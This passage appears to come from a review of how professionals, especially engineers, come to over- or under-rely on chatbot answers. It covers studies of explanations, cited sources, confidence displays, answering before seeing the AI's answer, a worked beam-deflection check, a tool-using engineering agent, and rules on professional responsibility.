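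Students are easier to recruit than professionals, but they may miss errors that an experienced engineer would notice. Two studies support this. Experienced participants did better in Jost and colleagues' experiment, and security-trained participants were cautious in Perry and others' study. But even professionals may not check answers in a study as they would at work. A freelancer who earns $60 for a practice website may check less carefully because they won't have to maintain it or explain a break-in to a client, while a professional who knows that researchers will examine the result may check more carefully.

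Experiments also end before most consequences appear. The physicians spent about half an hour on their questions, and the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study had two hours for both tasks. During a long project, tests, colleagues or suppliers may catch an error that the engineer accepted, which would make overreliance less harmful than the experiments suggest. But other people may build on the error before anyone finds it. If a wrong design load goes into twenty later calculations, all twenty results will be wrong, even if an engineer checks each calculation perfectly.

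Courts do provide evidence from real work. A database that Williams cites has recorded more than 2,293 incidents involving AI hallucinations, such as filings that cite nonexistent cases. These incidents show that lawyers and people who represent themselves accept wrong answers even when a judge may punish them for it. But the database can't show how often, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. It also covers only overreliance, because courts don't record when a lawyer ignores a correct argument from a chatbot and loses. This kind of evidence will therefore always make overreliance look like the larger problem.

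### Which mistake costs more as models improve

As models become more accurate, overreliance causes fewer wrong answers and underreliance causes more. Suppose an engineer answers 1,000 questions and is right on 700, about the same share as the physicians. A chatbot then gives its own answers, and its errors are independent of hers. She adopts 65% of right advice when she was wrong and resists 65% of wrong advice when she was right:

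| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers she kept despite right advice | Right answers she gave up for wrong advice | Right in the end | Right if she copied every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | 123 | 675 | 500 |
| 70% | 74 | 74 | 763 | 700 |
| 90% | 95 | 25 | 851 | 900 |
| 99% | 104 | 2 | 891 | 990 |

Accepting the chatbot's wrong answers and rejecting its right ones cause equal numbers of errors in the engineer's final answers when she and the chatbot are equally accurate. If the chatbot is less accurate than she is, accepting its wrong answers causes more errors, and if it is right less than about 56% of the time, she would do better to ignore it. If it is right 90% of the time, rejecting its right answers causes almost four times as many errors as accepting its wrong ones, and if it is right 99% of the time, rejecting its right answers causes more than 40 times as many.

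Every wrong answer counts equally in these numbers. That is partly reasonable, because an engineer who rejects right advice and keeps her own wrong answer puts an error on the drawing, just as she would by accepting a wrong answer, even if rejecting advice feels safer. The chatbot's mistakes could be worse than hers if they are stranger, harder for colleagues to notice, or repeated across every office that uses the same model. But if the chatbot is 99% accurate, its mistakes would have to be about 40 times as harmful as hers on average for the two kinds to do equal total damage.

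The example also assumes that the engineer works out her own answer first. The software engineers who turn to an LLM first have no answer of their own to keep. For them, underreliance mostly means spending time on checks that find nothing, or doing by hand what the chatbot already did correctly. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a 10-minute check that catches every error saves time on average when a missed error would waste more than 100 minutes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the error would have to waste more than 1,000 minutes, about two working days. A more accurate chatbot would therefore justify skipping the check on a throwaway script, but not on the calculation for a floor.

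Careful checking also gets harder to sustain as errors become rare. An engineer who checks 20 answers a week from a chatbot that is 99% accurate will come across an error about once every five weeks, which gives her little chance to learn what its errors look like. Even if she missed none, she would need almost three years to see 30 of them, and the chatbot will almost certainly have changed several times by then.

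A more accurate chatbot may not reduce the total number of errors, because people may use it more. A firm that goes from 1,000 answers a year at 90% accuracy to 10,000 at 99% still receives 100 wrong answers a year, but they are now mixed in with 9,900 right ones instead of 900.

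## What helps professionals rely on a chatbot when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Developers add explanations, links to sources and statements of confidence to a chatbot's answers, partly to help users notice wrong answers. Such an aid works if it widens the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If both shares rise equally, people have only become more trusting. Most experiments on these aids tested members of the public, often with a simulated AI, so they are only indirect evidence of what might help engineers.

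### Explanations

An explanation should let the reader follow the reasoning and find the step where it fails. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults recruited online. Each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a made-up LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

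| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

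Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. They took almost no extra time to read, but they made people less curious. People wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 28% of the time when it included one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that could have revealed the error. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. However, the contradictions arose by chance, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier for other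 reasons.

An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes the answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

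In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 squares on each side), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. They also chose the right exit more often overall, so they weren't simply rejecting more suggestions. But when the researchers wrote the route as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information but took much more effort to follow.

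The easiest explanation to check was a route that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as the engineers did in the earlier example about verifying answers.

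The maze explanations helped because anyone could trace the route and see whether the exit was right. Theta's paragraphs mostly listed facts that readers couldn't confirm without looking them up. An engineer should therefore gain more from a line-by-line calculation with units than from a paragraph of reasons. She can check each line even if the chatbot reached its answer in some other way.

### Sources

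Sources worked better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. They also added about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. People agreed with wrong answers more often when they came with both sources and an explanation than when they came with sources alone.

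Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but ignored them. Those who clicked took about twice as long per question. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources sometimes aren't.

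In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 93% of 13,945 respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, and 52% considered it very important. The survey can't show how many of them read the sources.

Reading a source doesn't always protect people either. In the study of 46 physicians by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians had to read every text that CORA, the AI system, cited and judge whether it supported CORA's answer. They were much more likely to follow an answer if they thought that at least one text supported it:

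| Physician's judgement of the cited texts | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians' judgement of the texts helped indicate whether CORA was right. It was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the physicians found a supporting text, compared with 65.8% on the others. But they relied on this clue too heavily, both when they found support and when they didn't. When a text seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

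They were also too quick to dismiss answers without supporting text. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians ended up right in 141 of these. They would have been right in 146 if they had followed CORA only when a text seemed to support it, and in 171 if they had always followed it. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases where physicians found no supporting text. When a citation was missing or irrelevant, it therefore made sense to look further rather than reject the answer.

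The groups for wrong answers were small. The physicians also rated the texts after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the texts more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so they can't show that the citations changed the physicians' minds.

Chanda and colleagues suspect that readers can mistake a text on the right subject for proof. An engineer could make the same mistake with a real clause from a design code that covers her type of beam but a different type of load. They suggest that designers test systems that show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic. Until such systems exist, the engineer has to check the clause for the exact value and conditions she needs.

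### Stated confidence

A chatbot could also tell users how sure it is of each answer. It is statistically calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. (Calibrated trust is different, because it describes the user's expectations.) Researchers often measure how far a model falls short with the expected calibration error. They sort its answers into groups by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

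Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%), and it states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

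A chatbot can be calibrated and still not help an engineer decide which answers to check. This one is right 72% of the time. If it attached "72% confident" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the engineer couldn't tell which answers to doubt. She also needs it to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. As in the earlier experiment with logic problems, researchers measure this by how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

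In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this measure to compare the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the confidence of people who read their answers. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to different tokens. Participants saw only the text of each answer and estimated the chance that it was right. The models' confidence scored between 75% and 78%, and the participants' estimates scored about 59% or 60%. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their usual explanations conveyed little of it.

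Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, answers began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence rose or fell strongly with the certainty expressed. In the subset of ratings where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

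However, matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve the participants' own answers. They rarely had the knowledge to find a better answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An engineer who can recalculate a result or look it up should benefit more from a warning.

More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with an LLM that was wrong on four of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on each uncertain word.

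People who saw shaded words agreed with the LLM more often. Showing one score for the whole answer, or one for each step, did not raise agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also searched the web less and opened fewer links, so they seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. Half of the LLM's answers were wrong and none of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so the extra agreement from shaded words can't have been mainly with correct answers.

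Villavicencio and colleagues calculated and displayed uncertainty differently for each group, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. The shading was based on each word's probability, while the LLM itself supplied the other scores. A word can have a low probability simply because several synonyms would fit. In a beam calculation, "roughly" might be shaded red while a wrong load stays unshaded.

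### Thinking before seeing the answer

Users can also decide for themselves before they see the chatbot's answer, which gives them something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people and a simulated AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar low-carbohydrate one. In one design, they chose first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

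The researchers first compared the three designs, as a group, with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of the ordinary designs also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. They then compared the designs within each group and found no significant differences. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
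|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that encourage thinking first | 57% | 27% |

Thinking first helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, a rough estimate is that people who thought first did slightly worse when it was right, at about 67% compared with 72%, though the difference could be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the designs as reducing reliance on correct suggestions.

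If that estimate is right, whether thinking first helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. The 19-point gain on wrong suggestions and the 5-point loss on right ones cancel out when about one suggestion in five is wrong. With an AI that is wrong once in 100 answers, the same effects would mean losing about 26 right answers for every error avoided.

People mildly disliked the designs that helped them most, and those who trusted or preferred a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. On a five-point scale, people rated the thinking-first designs as slightly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but average preference, trust and mental demand did not differ significantly. The thinking-first designs tended to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

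The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still gave up some right answers when CORA contradicted them. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show whether answering first helped.

In a newer experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks for which generative AI prepared a plan and a draft. After the AI had finished, but before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if one of its steps were different, some did both, and some did neither.

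Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental load. Doing both exercises may have been no better, or even worse. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so choosing an exercise by user ratings alone would have meant picking the less effective one. An engineer reviewing an agent's plan for a load analysis could ask what it assumes about the supports, the units and the load cases. Looking for assumptions is a different technique from committing to an answer first, so Ghosh and colleagues' result is not a replication of the earlier one.

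### Checks that engineers already use

Engineers had ways to catch wrong results long before chatbots, and several take less time than working out a full answer first. Suppose a structural engineer asks a chatbot how far a steel beam will sag in the middle under a load of 1,000 kilograms per metre. The beam spans 6 metres and rests on simple supports. The chatbot gives the right formula:

*δ* = 5*wL*⁴ / (384*EI*)

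Here *δ* is the sag, *w* is the force per metre and *L* is the span. *E* is the stiffness of steel, 200 gigapascals, and *I*, which is 4,000 cm⁴ for this beam, measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending.

The chatbot answers 2.1 mm, but it has used 1,000 newtons per metre for *w*. A kilogram is a unit of mass, and on Earth it weighs about 9.81 newtons, so the force is 9,810 newtons per metre and the beam will sag 20.7 mm. If the engineer's limit is the span divided by 360, or 16.7 mm, the chatbot's answer makes the beam look more than stiff enough when it will sag past the limit.

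The engineer can check the answer in five ways, though whether some of them find the error depends on how she does them. An order-of-magnitude estimate uses rounded numbers to find roughly how large the answer should be. A limiting-case check looks at an extreme situation where the answer is obvious. A unit check confirms that the units on both sides of an equation match and each input has the right unit. An independent recalculation solves the problem again, and a test runs the same method, such as the chatbot's code, on a problem with a known answer.

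| Check | Result | Error found? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the original question | About 20 mm, ten times the chatbot's answer | Yes |
| Limiting cases: a very short or very stiff beam | The sag approaches zero, as it should | No |
| Unit check on the formula | The answer comes out in metres, as it should | No |
| Unit check on the inputs | 1,000 kilograms have become 1,000 newtons | Yes |
| Recalculation from the chatbot's inputs | 2.1 mm again | No |
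| Recalculation from the original question | 20.7 mm | Yes |
| Test on a textbook beam with its load in newtons | Right answer | No |
| Test on a textbook beam with its load in kilograms | Answer about ten times too small | Yes |

The estimate takes about a minute. The engineer rounds the load to 10,000 newtons per metre and *L*⁴ to 1,300 m⁴, and *EI* comes to 8 million newton square metres. Multiplying the load by *L*⁴ and dividing by *EI* gives about 1.6 metres. Multiplying that by 5/384, or roughly 1/77, gives a sag of about 2 centimetres.

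She finds the error if she starts from the original question or runs a test that includes kilograms. If she copies "1,000 newtons per metre" from the chatbot's working, she copies the mistake too, however carefully she calculates. A second chatbot given the first one's working could also repeat the mistake.

The checks that miss this error catch others. If the chatbot had written *L*³ instead of *L*⁴, the unit check would have given a number with no unit instead of a length. If it had multiplied by *I* instead of dividing by it, a stiffer beam would have appeared to sag more, and the limiting case would have exposed the mistake. In the earlier bending-moment example, the chatbot used the formula for the wrong supports. The units were right and the answer was of the right order of magnitude, so finding that error would take a recalculation from the original question or someone who knows the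 formula.

A right answer normally passes all these checks, so they are less likely than a general warning to make the engineer reject it. But they take time. A full recalculation can take as long as the original task, and the engineer can make her own mistake in it. The support for these checks comes mainly from engineering practice and reasoning, since the experiments on explanations, sources and confidence did not test them.

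### Letting established tools do the calculation

A company can also have an LLM direct verified software, as the GKN Aerospace agent described earlier does. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues published this approach in March 2026 and call it DUCTILE. In their example, an engineer asks for the yield strength of a titanium alloy at 400 °C. A model without tools might give 880 megapascals, which is the value at room temperature, but one that queries a materials database can find the right value, 620 megapascals.

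In the trial, the agent prepared loads for a structure at the rear of a jet engine. The new data differed from the previous analysis in four ways:

- The file had a different format, which the old software couldn't read.
- Some points on the structure had new names, which would have stopped a later step.
- The forces were in imperial units instead of metric.
- The engine's manufacturer had asked for some forces to be multiplied by 1.04.

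An ordinary script would have stopped at the first two differences but could have missed the other two. After reading the task description, the company's written method and the previous analysis, the agent found all four differences and proposed a seven-step plan. Once the engineer approved it, the agent wrote a script that ran the company's loads program. The script stayed in the engineer's files, where she could read it and run it again.

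Two engineers tried the agent. The one who had used agents before approved the plan, let the agent finish and then inspected the script and results. The other, who hadn't, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Both got the same correct output. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call the trial illustrative and warn against generalising from two people.

The agent made no errors in the trial or in ten further runs, so the engineers never had a wrong result to reject. The trial shows that they could use the agent when it was right, but not whether either way of supervising it would have caught a mistake. An agent could still choose the wrong verified program or enter the wrong load.

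The approach also requires human effort. The company's written method left out steps that experienced engineers did from memory, and the researchers had to add them while building the agent. They also worry that supervising agents could be exhausting, and that companies may stop giving engineers time to develop the judgement that supervision requires. Going step by step may help engineers develop that judgement, because the second engineer learned how the task worked along the way.

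### Who is responsible for AI-assisted work?

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues leave responsibility for the results with the engineer, citing guidance from regulators and standards bodies, including a 2024 paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and documents on AI and safety from the International Organization for Standardization. Based on such sources, they say that engineers should review the agent's plan and sign off its outputs, and that the company should be able to trace every file to the step that produced it.

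Lawyers have similar duties, and their rules show that a professional body can demand a lot without giving people the means to do it. Williams describes a court rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. Under it, anyone who files a document must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the AI tools they used, review the document carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. Their signature confirms that they have done this, and a judge may penalise them if they haven't. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion allows a lighter review if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool.

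Williams objects that these rules substitute training, checklists and human review for evidence about how often the tools fail. Some legal aid programmes have even been told to track their own error rates. The New York courts' technology division approves AI tools for staff, but its approval means only that a tool is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. An engineering firm's list of approved chatbots could have the same weakness. The firm's IT department may have confirmed that a chatbot keeps drawings confidential without anyone testing whether it can size a beam.
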